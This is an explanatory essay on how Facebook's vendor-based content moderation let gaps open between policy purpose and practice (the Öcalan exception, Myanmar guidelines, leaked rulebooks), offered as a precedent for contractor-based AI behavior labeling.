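# Outsourced social media moderation as a precedent for policy drift in AI behavior labeling

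## Who wrote Facebook's rules and who applied them

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts stay up on an online platform. Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021, has its own employees write the rules about what users may post. Since about 2010, it has paid outside companies, or vendors, to supply most of the people who apply those rules.

Moderators and journalists have since described many decisions that followed the rules, or some local reading of them, but did not serve their purpose. Policy drift is a growing gap between a policy's purpose and how people apply it, which nobody with authority over the policy decided on. The subject has come up again because AI companies also use vendors, some of them the same ones, whose contractors judge a chatbot's answers against a written policy on how it should behave. How far Facebook's experience applies to AI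 companies depends first on how Facebook's arrangement worked.

### The path of one reported post

Suppose that in early 2019 a user in the United States reports this post as hateful: "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men." The post is one of more than three million items that users and automatic screening flag for possible removal each day, according to *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a study from New York University's business school. Software routes each report by language or type of violation, as Facebook's vice president of operations explained in *Hard Questions* (Silver, 2018).

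Suppose the post goes to Phoenix, Arizona, where the IT services company Cognizant ran a moderation site. Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, described the routine there, based on interviews with a dozen current and former employees. The post appears in a moderator's queue in a program called the Single Review Tool. The moderator decides whether it breaks the policy and, if so, which part. Removing a post that does break the policy, but for the wrong reason, counts as a mistake. This first-line work on large volumes of posts is called at-scale review.

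Facebook's moderators work from several texts. The Community Standards state what users may post. Facebook has published them in detail since April 2018, a year after the Guardian printed many of the leaked internal documents. The internal guidance is a longer set of instructions for moderators only. It came to include Known Questions, some 15,000 words of commentary on hard cases, which had been a separate document until 2018. Policy changes usually arrived every other Wednesday, and smaller clarifications almost daily, often as posts on Workplace, Facebook's social network for use inside companies.

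Whether the break-up post stays up depends on the most recent guidance. "I hate all men" had always violated the policy. In January 2019 Facebook told moderators to take recent romantic upheaval into account, and from then on the same statement could stay up if the post also mentioned a recent break-up. A moderator who had missed the update would take the post down.

A moderator in doubt could raise a hand to call over a "subject matter expert", another contractor who was supposed to know the policy better and earned a dollar an hour more. Of the roughly 1,500 decisions a moderator made in a week, Facebook picked 50 or 60 at random for audit, so auditors never saw at least 96 percent of them. A second Cognizant employee, the quality auditor, checked the sample, and full-time Facebook staff checked some of the auditor's decisions. The rate of agreement became the moderator's accuracy score.

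Apart from the audit, a case reaches Facebook's own staff through escalation, which means passing it up to specialists with more context and more freedom to judge. Silver says cases go to an escalations group in the operations department or to the content policy team, which writes the rules. Moderators told Newton that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising issues with Facebook, so ordinary posts probably seldom reached its staff this way.

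The people at the end of that route had quite different backgrounds from the people in Phoenix, and neither of the following descriptions mentions vendor moderators. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, described the policy team as lawyers, public relations professionals, former public-policy staff and crisis managers. Facebook (2018) responded to press criticism of its rule-making meetings in *Facts About Content Review on Facebook*, saying that they also included human rights experts, former police officers, academics and people who had studied extremist groups.

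The company wanted moderators to be consistent. Silver wrote that, in theory, two reviewers looking at the same post would always reach the same decision, but that judgments can vary when policies are not prescriptive enough. On this view, more detailed instructions would reduce disagreement, which helps to explain why there were so many layers of them.

### How the work moved to vendors

The early arrangement was much simpler. Dave Willner, who came to Facebook in 2008, told Barrett that in his second year he joined a team of 12 who worked from a single page of rules. They were to delete "things like Hitler and naked people", and whatever else made them feel bad in the stomach. Willner thought this worked tolerably because most users and most moderators were American students and recent graduates, so the moderators understood what they were looking at.

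Willner then led the writing of a 15,000-word replacement, which became the basis of the Community Standards. He wanted simple, concrete rules that people without legal training could apply consistently. The need for such rules grew once the people applying them no longer sat with the people who wrote them. By 2010 the in-house team could not keep up with user reports. Willner recalls little debate about outsourcing, which was "strictly a business-ops decision" because it cost less and let the company add staff quickly.

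Satariano and Isaac (2021), in a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted, trace the pressure back further, to 2007, when Facebook settled with New York's attorney general and agreed to remove pornography within 24 hours of a user flagging it. The volume overwhelmed the staff. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, helped champion outsourcing, and by 2011 Facebook was using oDesk, a service that recruited freelancers. After the news site Gawker reported in 2012 that some of these freelancers earned as little as a dollar an hour, Facebook found another partner in Accenture, a large consulting firm that already did accounting work for it. Facebook employees flew to Manila and Warsaw that year to train Accenture's first moderators. From 2012 to 2021 Facebook hired at least ten consulting and staffing firms for moderation, and subcontractors were also involved.

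Barrett gives the figures below, except for the first ratio, which follows from his numbers by division.

| Year | Users | Moderators | Users per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2009 | 100 million | 12 | About 8 million |
| 2013 | Over 1 billion | About 1,000 | About 1 million |
| 2016 | 1.7 billion | 4,500 | About 378,000 |
| 2020 | About 2.5 billion | 15,000 | About 160,000 |

Facebook had 15,000 reviewers by the end of 2018. It is unclear how many worked for vendors, because Facebook's count combined full-time employees, contractors and vendor staff, and the company declined to tell Barrett the proportions. He was nonetheless confident that vendors employed the overwhelming majority. By January 2022, Meta was writing that its partner companies alone employed more than 15,000 reviewers.

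Cost and flexibility may not fully explain the outsourcing. Sarah T. Roberts, an information scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one of the first to study this workforce, told Barrett that outsourcing was "a way to achieve plausible deniability" because the people doing critical work are technically not the platform's employees. Facebook relied on that distinction at least once, when American moderators sued over the psychological harm of the work and the company argued that it was not liable because firms like Accenture employed them. Satariano and Isaac report that the judge ruled against Facebook, which settled for $52 million in 2020. Its argument in court does not show that deniability was the motive ten years earlier, and Willner's account suggests that nobody thought very hard about it at the time.

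### Accenture and Cognizant

Accenture became the largest of the vendors. According to Satariano and Isaac, it supplied about 300 moderators in 2015 and about 3,000 a year later. By 2021 it employed more than a third of the 15,000 moderators, and its contracts with Facebook, which also covered some other services, were worth at least $500 million a year. Staffing records for May 2021 list 5,655 moderators in seven locations, from 1,900 in Manila and 1,300 in Mumbai down to 225 in Dublin. The offices were spread across three continents and each had its own managers, but all were supposed to apply one policy identically. Accenture's monthly invoices to Facebook listed the hours worked and the volume of content reviewed. Accenture received $50 or more for each hour an American moderator worked, while starting pay in some American cities was $18 an hour.

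Pierre Nanterme, Accenture's chief executive in 2017, questioned whether the work was ethical and whether it suited a company that sold high-margin expertise. Julie Sweet, who took over in 2019, ordered a formal review. Consultants watched moderators at work, and the office in Austin, Texas, was audited. Sweet and her head of human resources were worried about the psychological toll and the firm's reputation, but the executives in charge of the Facebook account answered that the problems were manageable and the client too lucrative to lose. Accenture kept Facebook as a client, but it gave moderators a two-page warning about the risks to their mental health, listed moderation as a risk in its annual report, and required senior approval for new moderation contracts. The review does not seem to have examined whether moderators were deciding posts well, at least as participants described it to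 the Times.

Facebook's public description of how it supervised its vendors had a similar emphasis. Facebook's *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019) promised regular audits of every outsourcing partner to check that each was honoring its contract and caring properly for its staff. The company relied on the accuracy score, rather than these audits, to check how each site interpreted the policy.

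Newton described Cognizant's Phoenix site, which had about 1,000 moderators, more closely than any other vendor workplace. A moderator there earned $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee received $240,000 in salary, bonuses and stock. One moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, handled up to 400 items a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Facebook has always denied setting quotas, and Newton did not find one, but managers asked Miguel to explain himself when his daily number fell into the 200s. Facebook (2019) promised in May of that year to raise pay for vendors' reviewers in the United States to at least $18 an hour, compared with the $15 Phoenix had been paying, and to pay more in the most expensive cities.

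Some of the working conditions Newton found bear directly on moderators' judgment. Most of the former moderators he spoke to had left after about a year, which is not long to master a rulebook that changed every two weeks. Several said colleagues had come to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing, and one quality auditor was promoting the idea that the Earth is flat. These are the recollections of a dozen people, most under pseudonyms, and a Facebook spokeswoman said they did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors. They are evidence that such things could happen at a vendor site, but weaker evidence of how often they did.

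Cognizant announced in October 2019 that it would leave this part of the business and cut about 6,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Brian Humphries, told analysts that deciding whether content violated a client's standards was not part of the company's strategic vision. According to a Reuters story in The Wire, *Facebook Contractor Cognizant to Exit Some Content Moderation Businesses*, a spokesman would not say whether the Verge's reporting had played a part, but said the company was not leaving moderation completely. A year later, Cognizant (2020) reported that the exit had reduced quarterly revenue growth in its communications, media and technology division by 9.2 percentage points. Facebook planned to move some of the work to a Texas site run by another vendor, Genpact. Whatever the Phoenix staff had learned about applying the written rules was harder to transfer than the rules themselves.

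A November 2024 version of Meta's *How review teams work* still describes the same basic arrangement, with automatic screening, then queues of posts for individual reviewers, then escalation to the company's own specialists. Meta first said in March 2026 that it would soon rely less on vendors and more on AI, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported.

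### AI behavior labeling

In AI behavior labeling, raters score or compare AI answers against written instructions, and the developer uses many such judgments to train or test a model. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Who is Michael Jackson?", and a rater has to choose between two answers. One is clear and full but dates his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The other has no errors but leaves out most of his career. The guidelines that Google's contractors worked from in 2023 use this same mistake as an example and call it minor in the context of the question. A rater who follows them would probably pick the first answer, whatever he or she thinks of wrong dates.

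That example comes from Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, which describes a similar chain of firms. The raters worked for vendors, including Accenture and the data-labeling company Appen. They said they never heard from Google directly about the AI work; everything came through their employer, and they could reply only through a comment box on each task. Google said it was not their employer and that its suppliers set the workers' hours and tasks. A worker at another vendor, GlobalLogic, described much the same job to the Guardian, in a report reproduced by Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*. She said she read a prompt and two responses, then picked the response that fitted the guidelines better.

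Cognizant (2025) also entered this market, six years after announcing that judging content against clients' standards was outside its strategy. Its new service includes human feedback for "aligning AI model behavior with human preferences and values", under the client's oversight. The large technology companies spread the work across many suppliers, as Facebook did. *Straight to content*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinationals, linked Amazon to 18 suppliers of human data work, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each.

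The overlap in firms matters more because the tasks are similar. *AURA* (2024), a study of the well-being of people who do such work, defines content moderation as reviewing material to flag what may violate a platform's policy, and data labeling as reviewing or categorizing material under specific guidelines to help train a model. In both cases, a person reviews material using rules that someone else wrote. AI companies also have such rules. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the company's policy on model behavior and said that it was meant, among other uses, as guidelines for the "AI trainers" who supply human feedback.

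*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, by the platform moderation scholar Tarleton Gillespie with Shaw and colleagues (2024), finds that AI testing resembles the early years of commercial moderation. The categories of harm are strikingly similar, and the work is moving from employees to outside vendors, often overseas. The essay is based on their earlier research and general observation, with no new data on raters. It is about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke a model into bad behavior, so it supports the comparison for rating work only by extension.

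More direct evidence comes from *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a study of how people applied an AI safety policy. Some annotators marked an exchange as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the model had answered safely. They had misunderstood the task, which clearer instructions might fix. Others marked an answer as unsafe when the model changed the subject instead of refusing. The reference labels counted those answers as safe, but the written policy did not specify whether changing the subject was good enough, and the study acknowledges that the annotators' view had some merit.

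## What policy drift is and what it is not

Policy drift requires a growing gap between a policy's purpose and how people apply it, one that nobody with authority over the policy decided on. People often disagree about how to apply a policy, as the annotators did over answers that changed the subject, but most of that disagreement is not drift.

Drift is measured against the policy's purpose rather than its wording, so moderators can drift while following their instructions exactly, if those instructions no longer serve the purpose. "Growing" means that practice is further from the purpose than it once was. The gap may widen over years or open in a single day, but it has to affect a whole class of decisions. The people with authority over the policy must also not have chosen to handle such cases this way. At Facebook, those people are the content policy team and the executives above it. A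 vendor's managers have no authority over the policy, although they can change what happens at their own site.

### The older meaning in political science

Political scientists use the word in a wider sense. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, applied it to changes in "the operation or effect of policies" that happen without significant changes in their structure. His subject was American social programs since the 1970s. Most of them survived formally intact, but work became less secure and families less stable, so the same programs covered a smaller share of the risks people faced.

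His main example is a pension law that Congress passed in 1974. A clause that hardly anyone noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer financed them directly. Until then the states alone had regulated private health insurance, and most plans pooled the risks of many firms. Companies rushed to set up their own plans. After that, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

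Hacker thought that drift could be inadvertent but that much of it was deliberate, because people who liked the result blocked any update. Policy drift in content moderation is a narrower notion. It excludes cases where someone with authority over a policy sees the gap and chooses to leave it open, because that person has made a decision.

Hacker expected drift where a policy was hard to change both formally and from within. He set out four possibilities:

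| | Hard to redirect from within | Easy to redirect from within |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to change formally** | Drift | Conversion |
| **Easy to change formally** | Layering | Revision |

Layering means adding a new policy on top of the old one. Conversion, a term Hacker took from the political scientist Kathleen Thelen, means that people working within a policy use it for new purposes. Conversion is easier when the policy leaves its administration to others or has no clear aims.

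Facebook's policy team changed the rules every two weeks and no legislature could block it, so Facebook does not belong in the top row. Under Hacker's scheme, we would expect Facebook to simply revise a policy that had stopped working. But in the two best-documented cases, involving a Kurdish prisoner and an extremist group in Myanmar, the gap seems to have persisted because the people who could have closed it did not know about it.

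A gap can go unnoticed in several ways. Guidance may get lost, and moderators no longer see it. Moderators may keep following guidance after the facts have changed. Or they may be following another instruction that contradicts the policy.

### Lost guidance: the Öcalan exception

The best record of lost guidance is the Oversight Board's July 2021 decision *Öcalan’s isolation*. The Board is an independent body that Facebook set up to review difficult content decisions. Facebook must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts and respond to its recommendations, though it doesn't have to adopt them.

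Abdullah Öcalan is a founding member of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the United States, the European Union and Turkey list as a terrorist organization. He has been in prison on the Turkish island of Imrali since 1999. Facebook designates both him and the PKK under its policy on dangerous individuals and organizations, which also covers Instagram. Moderators remove posts that support either of them. The policy's stated aim is to "prevent and disrupt real-world harm".

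In 2017, partly in response to international concern about Öcalan's imprisonment, Facebook gave its moderators an exception that allowed users to discuss the conditions of a designated person's confinement. In 2018, the company moved to a new review system and failed to transfer the exception, which it also had not shared throughout its policy team. Moderators could in theory have looked it up in a training annex, but Facebook admitted that it was difficult to find during normal review.

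In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan with the words "y'all ready for this conversation". In the caption, the user wrote that it was time to talk about ending his isolation, and suggested hunger strikes, protests, legal action, op-eds, reading groups and memes. The user did not mention the PKK, endorse violence or call for Öcalan's release. Facebook's software flagged the post, and on February 12 a moderator removed it as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. The user appealed. Facebook replied that it lacked the capacity to review the decision because of the pandemic, but a second moderator reviewed the post anyway and upheld the removal. Both moderators were probably working without the exception, in which case the second review was not much of a safeguard.

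The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which took the case on April 20. While preparing its explanation for the Board, Facebook came across the 2017 exception and restored the post on April 23.

Nobody knows how many other posts moderators wrongly removed during those three years. Facebook told the Board that it was "not technically feasible" to find out. Facebook's statistics could not have revealed the problem either, because the company did not collect error rates for individual rules within the policy or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance. The Board suspected that moderators had wrongly removed many posts, which is plausible, but the only evidence is one post.

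The lost exception may not fully explain that one removal. The Board held that the post should have stayed up even without the exception, because it supported neither violence nor the PKK. Facebook's internal guidance defined a call to action in support of a dangerous organization as directing an audience to do something to further the organization or its cause. A moderator could easily read an appeal for hunger strikes on Öcalan's behalf that way, and the exception would have made clear that the post was allowed. The Board blamed both the breadth of the word "support" and the loss of the exception.

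### Why it took three years to notice

Moderators were working without the exception, and members of the policy team who had never seen it had no reason to notice that it was missing. Users had only the public rules, which prohibited support but did not define that term until June 2021 and never mentioned the exception. Someone whose post about Öcalan's prison conditions was removed could complain that the removal was unfair, but could not know that it broke Facebook's own rules. The Oversight Board wrote of users that public rules "empower them to point out Facebook's mistakes".

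Facebook had claimed to be more open than this. In December 2018, when the exception was already missing, it wrote that it had published its internal enforcement guidelines that year. It had a reason to withhold some details, since people who know exactly where the limits are can exploit them. The Board accepted this concern but found it unacceptable to hide key rules on what does not count as support.

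Publishing the exception would not have stopped Facebook from losing it. Facebook would probably have discovered the loss sooner, but only if an affected user had read the rules closely and appealed. The user whose case revealed the loss did not know about the exception. Facebook found the exception because it had to justify the removal in writing to someone outside the company.

### What the Board recommended and what Facebook did

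The Board made twelve recommendations. The company answered them in August 2021, in Meta's *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK*, and reported on its progress in two quarterly updates, Meta (2021) and Meta (2022). The Oversight Board later assessed how far the company had carried out each one. These five bear most directly on the lost exception:

| Recommendation | Meta's response | The Board's assessment |
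|---|---|---|
| Restore the exception and train all moderators on it | Reported complete in November 2021 | Meta reported it but published nothing to demonstrate it |
| Publish the results of a search for other lost policies | Reported complete in February 2022 | Partly carried out |
| Recognize in the policy's rationale that discussing human rights can advance safety | Changed the public policy in December 2021 to allow such discussion | Carried out |
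| Explain what "support" excludes | Relied on the same change, and gave moderators examples | Carried out |
| Publish error rates for the rules on praise and support | Declined | Declined |

Facebook took longer to restore the exception than to restore the post. By June 29, more than two months after finding the exception, the company had still not put it back into the moderators' guidance, although it was working on a broader revision. In August it promised to do so within two weeks. The omission was arguably no longer drift during those months, because people at headquarters knew about it and left it uncorrected.

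After searching for other lost policies, Meta wrote that its reviewers were correctly implementing all established policies. It said it had found and fixed only two pieces of outdated guidance, both in training materials, with "little to no impact" on decisions. It did not identify them or say how long they had been out of date, although the Board had asked for this information. Meta described the exercise as a review of internal guidance, which can establish that the right text is available but not that moderators apply it.

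A Meta spokeswoman also declined to tell Reuters how the policy had gone missing, NDTV reported. Meta said in 2021 that its systems were not designed to record enforcement and errors for individual rules, and the following year it dropped the idea of publishing such figures. Unless it has since started keeping them internally, the loss of another small exception would be just as hard to detect. Meta also rejected the Board's advice to check the training data of its automated systems for errors caused by the original loss.

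### Stale guidance: the Balkans file

*Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* (New York Times, 2019, reprinted from December 2018) drew on more than 1,400 pages leaked by a Facebook employee. The documents were dozens of presentations and spreadsheets from different parts of the company, with no master file. When documents are scattered like this, one can easily go unchecked for years.

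Facebook had not updated its file on the Balkans since 2016. The file listed Ratko Mladic, the Bosnian war criminal, as a fugitive, although he had been in custody since 2011. This well-remembered mistake is a poor example of guidance going stale, because the information was already five years out of date at the last update. Whoever revised the file in 2016 either overlooked the mistake or introduced it. It probably also did little harm, since extremists celebrate Mladic whether or not he is in prison.

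The file's omissions were a more serious problem. Jasmin Mujanovic, an expert on the Balkans, told the Times that the guidelines looked dangerously out of date and barely covered the ultranationalist groups stirring up political violence there. Facebook often asked moderators to look for the names and logos of banned groups, because that is easier than judging when a political view is dangerous. Moderators who follow their instructions perfectly may therefore leave up posts that praise a new group if it is not on the list. The Times did not trace a particular wrong decision to the Balkans file, and Facebook said it had since updated some of the leaked documents.

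This form of drift is closest to Hacker's, because the text stays the same while the world changes. Temporary instructions are especially prone to it. In June 2018 Facebook told moderators to let users praise the Taliban, which it normally forbade, if they mentioned the group's decision to enter a cease-fire. An allowance like that makes sense only while the cease-fire matters, and somebody has to remember to withdraw it.

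### Contradictory instructions: Myanmar

In the spring of 2018, Facebook banned any positive mention of Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group that had been using the platform since 2014 to incite violence against Muslims in Myanmar. Months later, activists there were puzzled to find that posts supporting the group were still widespread. Facebook's guidelines on hate speech in Myanmar told moderators not to remove them. The company corrected the guidelines only after The New York Times asked about them.

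Nearly every Facebook employee who spoke to the Times had cited the company's response in Myanmar, including this ban, as proof of its competence. Headquarters evidently believed the ban was in force, while moderators had been given written instructions to do the opposite. This was worse than losing the rule, because a moderator with no instruction about a group can still apply the general policy against hate speech, but one following the Myanmar guidelines has been told to leave the post alone.

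The Times called it a paperwork error and did not establish where the instruction came from. The instruction may have predated the ban, in which case it was also stale. In other cases, the competing rule came from a vendor site rather than Facebook.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced the largest changes to Meta's moderation in years. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) reported that the company ended its fact-checking program and dropped restrictions on some criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people. Users could now allege that someone was mentally ill because of their sexual orientation. Ten current and former employees told Platformer that the changes were likely to increase harmful speech substantially. They may well have been right, but the changes were not drift, because the chief executive made the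 decision and announced it in a video.

One of the changes comes closer to policy drift. Meta kept its rules against less serious violations but stopped scanning for them, and would act only when a user reported a post. The operation of those rules changed a great deal while their text did not, which fits the wording of Hacker's definition, but it does not count as policy drift because Meta chose the change. Meta also deleted the policy sentence acknowledging that hateful speech can promote offline violence. Anyone measuring drift at Meta after these changes has to decide whether to measure it against the policy's old purpose or its new one.

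Applying a bad rule as Facebook intended is not drift either. In one of the leaked slides, Facebook told moderators in India that any post degrading an entire religion broke Indian law and that they should flag it for removal. The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun pointed out that the law prohibits such speech only under certain conditions, for instance when the speaker intends to inflame violence. Facebook had misunderstood the law, but the moderators who followed the rule were doing what the company wanted.

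Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, told the Times that even 99 percent accuracy would leave many mistakes. With three million items flagged each day, there would be 30,000 mistakes a day. If these are scattered among different rules and go in different directions, the policy has not moved. Policy drift involves many moderators making the same mistake for the same reason. A useful test is whether another competent moderator with the same instructions would probably have made the mistake too. The removal of the Öcalan post meets this test, at least on the evidence of two moderators. The removal of the break-up post, which resulted from a missed update, does not meet it unless the whole site missed the update.

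The hardest case is when moderators depart from a policy's text in a way that better serves its purpose. Suppose that in 2019 moderators at one vendor site had agreed among themselves to leave up posts about Öcalan's prison conditions because the posts were plainly harmless. They would have departed without permission from the guidance they could see, and treated users differently from every other site. But their decisions would have been closer to the policy's aim and to the exception Facebook had written. This is not drift, because drift is a matter of the gap between practice and purpose, which they would have narrowed. It might still be a bad way to run a moderation system, because headquarters would not have known about the practice, and it could have disappeared as easily as the exception did.

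### When nobody wrote the purpose down

This assumes that one can tell what a policy is for. In the Öcalan case that was easy, because Facebook had written an exception covering exactly this kind of post. The Board also concluded that the removal did not serve the policy's general aim of preventing real-world harm. Without the written exception, the Board would have had only that argument, which Facebook could have disputed more easily.

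A stated aim is still much better than none. By early 2022, Meta's Community Standards explained that each section begins with a "policy rationale" setting out its aims, followed by the specific rules. Facebook's first moderators had a single page of rules with no such rationale, and its purpose existed mainly in their shared instincts. If a later team had applied that page differently, an outsider could have shown that practice had changed, but would have struggled to show that it had got worse. Tarleton Gillespie goes further and doubts that there was ever a settled policy.

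When a practice has no written purpose, the reaction of the people in charge offers some evidence of what they intended. If they reverse the practice as soon as they learn of it, they probably never wanted it. Facebook corrected the Myanmar guidelines when the Times asked about them, and its earlier ban confirms that it had not wanted what the guidelines said. Without a record like that, the inference is weaker, because a company facing questions from a newspaper has a strong reason to claim that it never wanted the practice.

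A company can also have purposes for a policy that it would rather not publish. Before Pakistan's elections in July 2018, Facebook gave moderators a 40-page document on the country's parties and likely trends. According to The New York Times, it warned them against creating a "PR fire" through any action that might damage Facebook's reputation or expose it to legal risk. A moderator who removed a harmless but politically awkward post would have roughly followed this document but departed from Facebook's public aim of giving people a voice. Whether that is drift depends on which purpose one attributes to the policy, and this can't be determined from the moderator's decision.

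## How broad standards became brittle rules

Facebook's first moderators had one page of rules and relied on their own reactions for everything else. Over the next ten years, the company replaced most of that judgment with written instructions about details a moderator could see on the screen. Legal scholars would call this a move from standards to rules. Their work helps explain why a company making millions of decisions would want rules, and why some of those rules fail badly.

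### Rules and standards

A standard states an aim, which the person applying it has to interpret. A rule lists observable features, so people can apply it without asking what it is for. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, illustrates the difference with a police officer. If she is told to "ensure safe driving", she has to decide which drivers are dangerous. If she is told to ticket anyone who drives faster than 55 miles an hour, she only has to measure speeds, and she has no authority to let off a fast driver who is endangering nobody.

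A rule is a generalization, so it will fit some cases badly. It is over-inclusive when it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases its purpose does give reason to cover. Suppose a restaurant puts up a "No dogs allowed" sign, another of Schauer's examples, to keep animals from disturbing the diners. The sign is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does not mention bears or pigs.

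For Schauer, whether the sign is a rule depends on what the staff do when the guide dog arrives. If they let the dog in because it won't bother anyone, they are deciding by the sign's purpose and using the sign as a rule of thumb. If they turn it away because it is a dog, they are treating the generalization as "entrenched", which means they follow it even where it does not serve its purpose. Facebook wanted moderators to treat its guidance as entrenched. According to The New York Times, the company told them to follow the rules blindly, hoping to prevent bias and enforce consistency.

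Almost every rule is over- or under-inclusive, and the people who write it often know this. Legislators who set the driving age at sixteen understand that some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some forty-year-olds do not. A brittle rule is worse because, in cases they did not foresee, it gives results that are clearly wrong by the rule's own purpose.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of the two. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because each person who uses it has to work out what it means for the case at hand. Rules therefore become more attractive as the number of decisions grows. Suppose Facebook spends 1,000 hours of staff time on a rule that saves moderators 20 seconds per use and applies to one percent of the three million items flagged each day. The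 rule would save moderators about 167 hours a day, so within a week it would save more time than it took to create. This calculation leaves out the harm from the wrong decisions that brittle rules produce.

Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law, since a rule can be very complicated. Extra detail may make a rule fit its purpose better, but it also makes it harder to write, remember and apply. Facebook replaced standards with rules, then spent years making the rules more complicated.

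### How Facebook made the change

Dave Willner, who later ran Facebook's content policy, recalled in The New Yorker's *Why Facebook Can't Fix Itself* that the early page of guidelines was "just a bunch of examples". Some entries, such as the one on naked people, were close to rules. The catch-all for anything else that felt wrong was looser than a standard, because it referred to the moderator's feelings and stated no aim.

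According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, Willner was reviewing about 15,000 photos a day and did not find the page rigorous enough. Early drafts of a replacement still told moderators to remove things that were mean, racist or bullying. He has explained that those words call for value judgments, and that forty college students told to delete all racist speech will not agree on what is racist. He came to see the job as a kind of technical writing. He said a company cannot tell people to delete photos of ugly clothes, but it can tell them to delete photos of orange hats, which moderators anywhere in the world can recognize. However, the instruction is only as good as the match between orange hats and ugly clothes, and the moderator cannot improve that match.

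Facebook's rule on threats shows the same change in more detail. Willner's boss, Jud Hoffman, told ProPublica that his team relied on John Stuart Mill's principle that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to exercise power over people against their will. Under the standard the team derived from this principle, moderators should remove credible threats but leave up threats that nobody was likely to carry out.

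A moderator cannot tell from a stranger's post whether the stranger means to carry out a threat. So Hoffman's team had moderators remove any post that specified three of four details: the time, the place, the method and the target. This test is much easier to apply than "credible threat", and two moderators are more likely to agree on the result. But the details are a proxy for whether a threat is credible, which is itself a proxy for the harm the team was trying to prevent.

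Hate speech was more difficult. Hoffman recalled that Facebook did not want people using the most offensive racial slur as an attack, but could not simply ban the word because that could have been insensitive to African Americans. Although he thought so much depended on context that an objective decision was almost impossible, Facebook kept writing rules for hate speech.

### What the leaked rulebooks contained

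Outsiders first saw these rules in detail in February 2012, when Gawker published "Abuse Standards 6.1: Operation Manual for Live Content Moderators". The leaker was Amine Derkaoui, a 21-year-old Moroccan who had worked for Facebook through the freelance service oDesk. TheBlaze's *To delete or not to delete* (2012) reported that he wanted revenge for his low wage and for not getting past the training program. He said the document was part of a 17-page instruction book.

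*The dirty job of keeping Facebook clean* (2012), by Tarleton Gillespie for the Social Media Collective, compares the manual with Facebook's public rules of the time. Facebook told users that it would remove anything "inappropriately sexual". It told moderators to remove any obvious sexual activity, even if hands or clothes hid the naked parts, but to allow kissing and groping, including between people of the same sex. A moderator who disapproved of gay couples therefore had a written instruction, absent from the public rules, to allow photos of them kissing or groping.

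Other instructions attracted ridicule. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed to the rule that crushed heads and limbs were acceptable as long as no insides were showing, and to the ban on photos of sleeping people with things drawn on their faces. Gillespie thought that any company writing such detailed rules in advance would end up with specifics that sounded sillier than its general guidelines. That seems right about the manual's tone, but some of its rules had serious consequences. The rules against graphic images and speech had no exception for news, so moderators had to treat a war reporter's photo like one posted for entertainment.

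In 2012 moderators already had to remove support for Abdullah Öcalan and the PKK, but the manual listed this rule under "international compliance", along with bans on maps of Kurdistan and images of burning Turkish flags. By 2021 Facebook said it removed such support to prevent real-world harm. It is unclear whether the later rule grew out of the earlier one. If it did, its purpose changed while the moderators' task stayed much the same, so they would not have noticed.

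The Guardian published the next large leak, from an unnamed source, in May 2017. *Facebook's secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*, the Irish Times reprint of the Guardian's main report, describes more than 100 training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts, with guidance on subjects as specific as match-fixing and cannibalism. Columbia Journalism Review noted that one slide deck appeared to be for training moderators in the Philippines.

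By then Facebook had reversed its position on graphic news. *Facebook's Content Screening Guidelines Leaked* (Morris, 2017) summarized the company's general approach as allowing violent images because they were important for public awareness. Moderators marked videos of violent deaths as disturbing but usually left them up. There is no sign that this large policy change was drift, since the new guidance gave the reason for it.

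The 2017 files also show that the rule on threats had come to require moderators to delete "Someone shoot Trump", while allowing them to leave up instructions for breaking a woman's neck and a remark that a little girl should keep to herself "before daddy breaks her face". Facebook reasoned that people often use violent language to express frustration, so a threat is not credible until it becomes specific.

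Hoffman's older test gives similar results. The neck instructions contain a method but no particular target, time or place, so they score one out of four. The post about Trump scores two. Moderators removed it only because heads of state had special protection. The remark about the girl also scores two at most, but it may well be the most dangerous of the three. A father who threatens his daughter has no reason to give a time and place, because they live in the same house. Specific details are a reasonable sign of danger in a stranger's threat, but a poor one in threats at home, where much violence takes place.

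In April 2018 Facebook published 27 pages of Community Standards. *Here's What Facebook Won't Let You Post* (Lapowsky and Levy, 2018) described them as virtually the entire playbook that moderators used. Eight months later it became clear that there was much more. An employee had given The New York Times over 1,400 pages, fearing that the company had too much power, had too little oversight and was making too many mistakes. The hate speech guidelines alone took up 200 pages. They sorted attacks into three tiers of severity and listed six "designated dehumanizing comparisons", such as comparing Jews to rats.

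Another unnamed source gave the Guardian a fourth set of documents, dated December 2020. The Guardian's *Decoding emojis and defining 'support'* describes more than 300 pages, in which Facebook told its mostly outsourced moderators which emojis counted as praise and which as condemnation.

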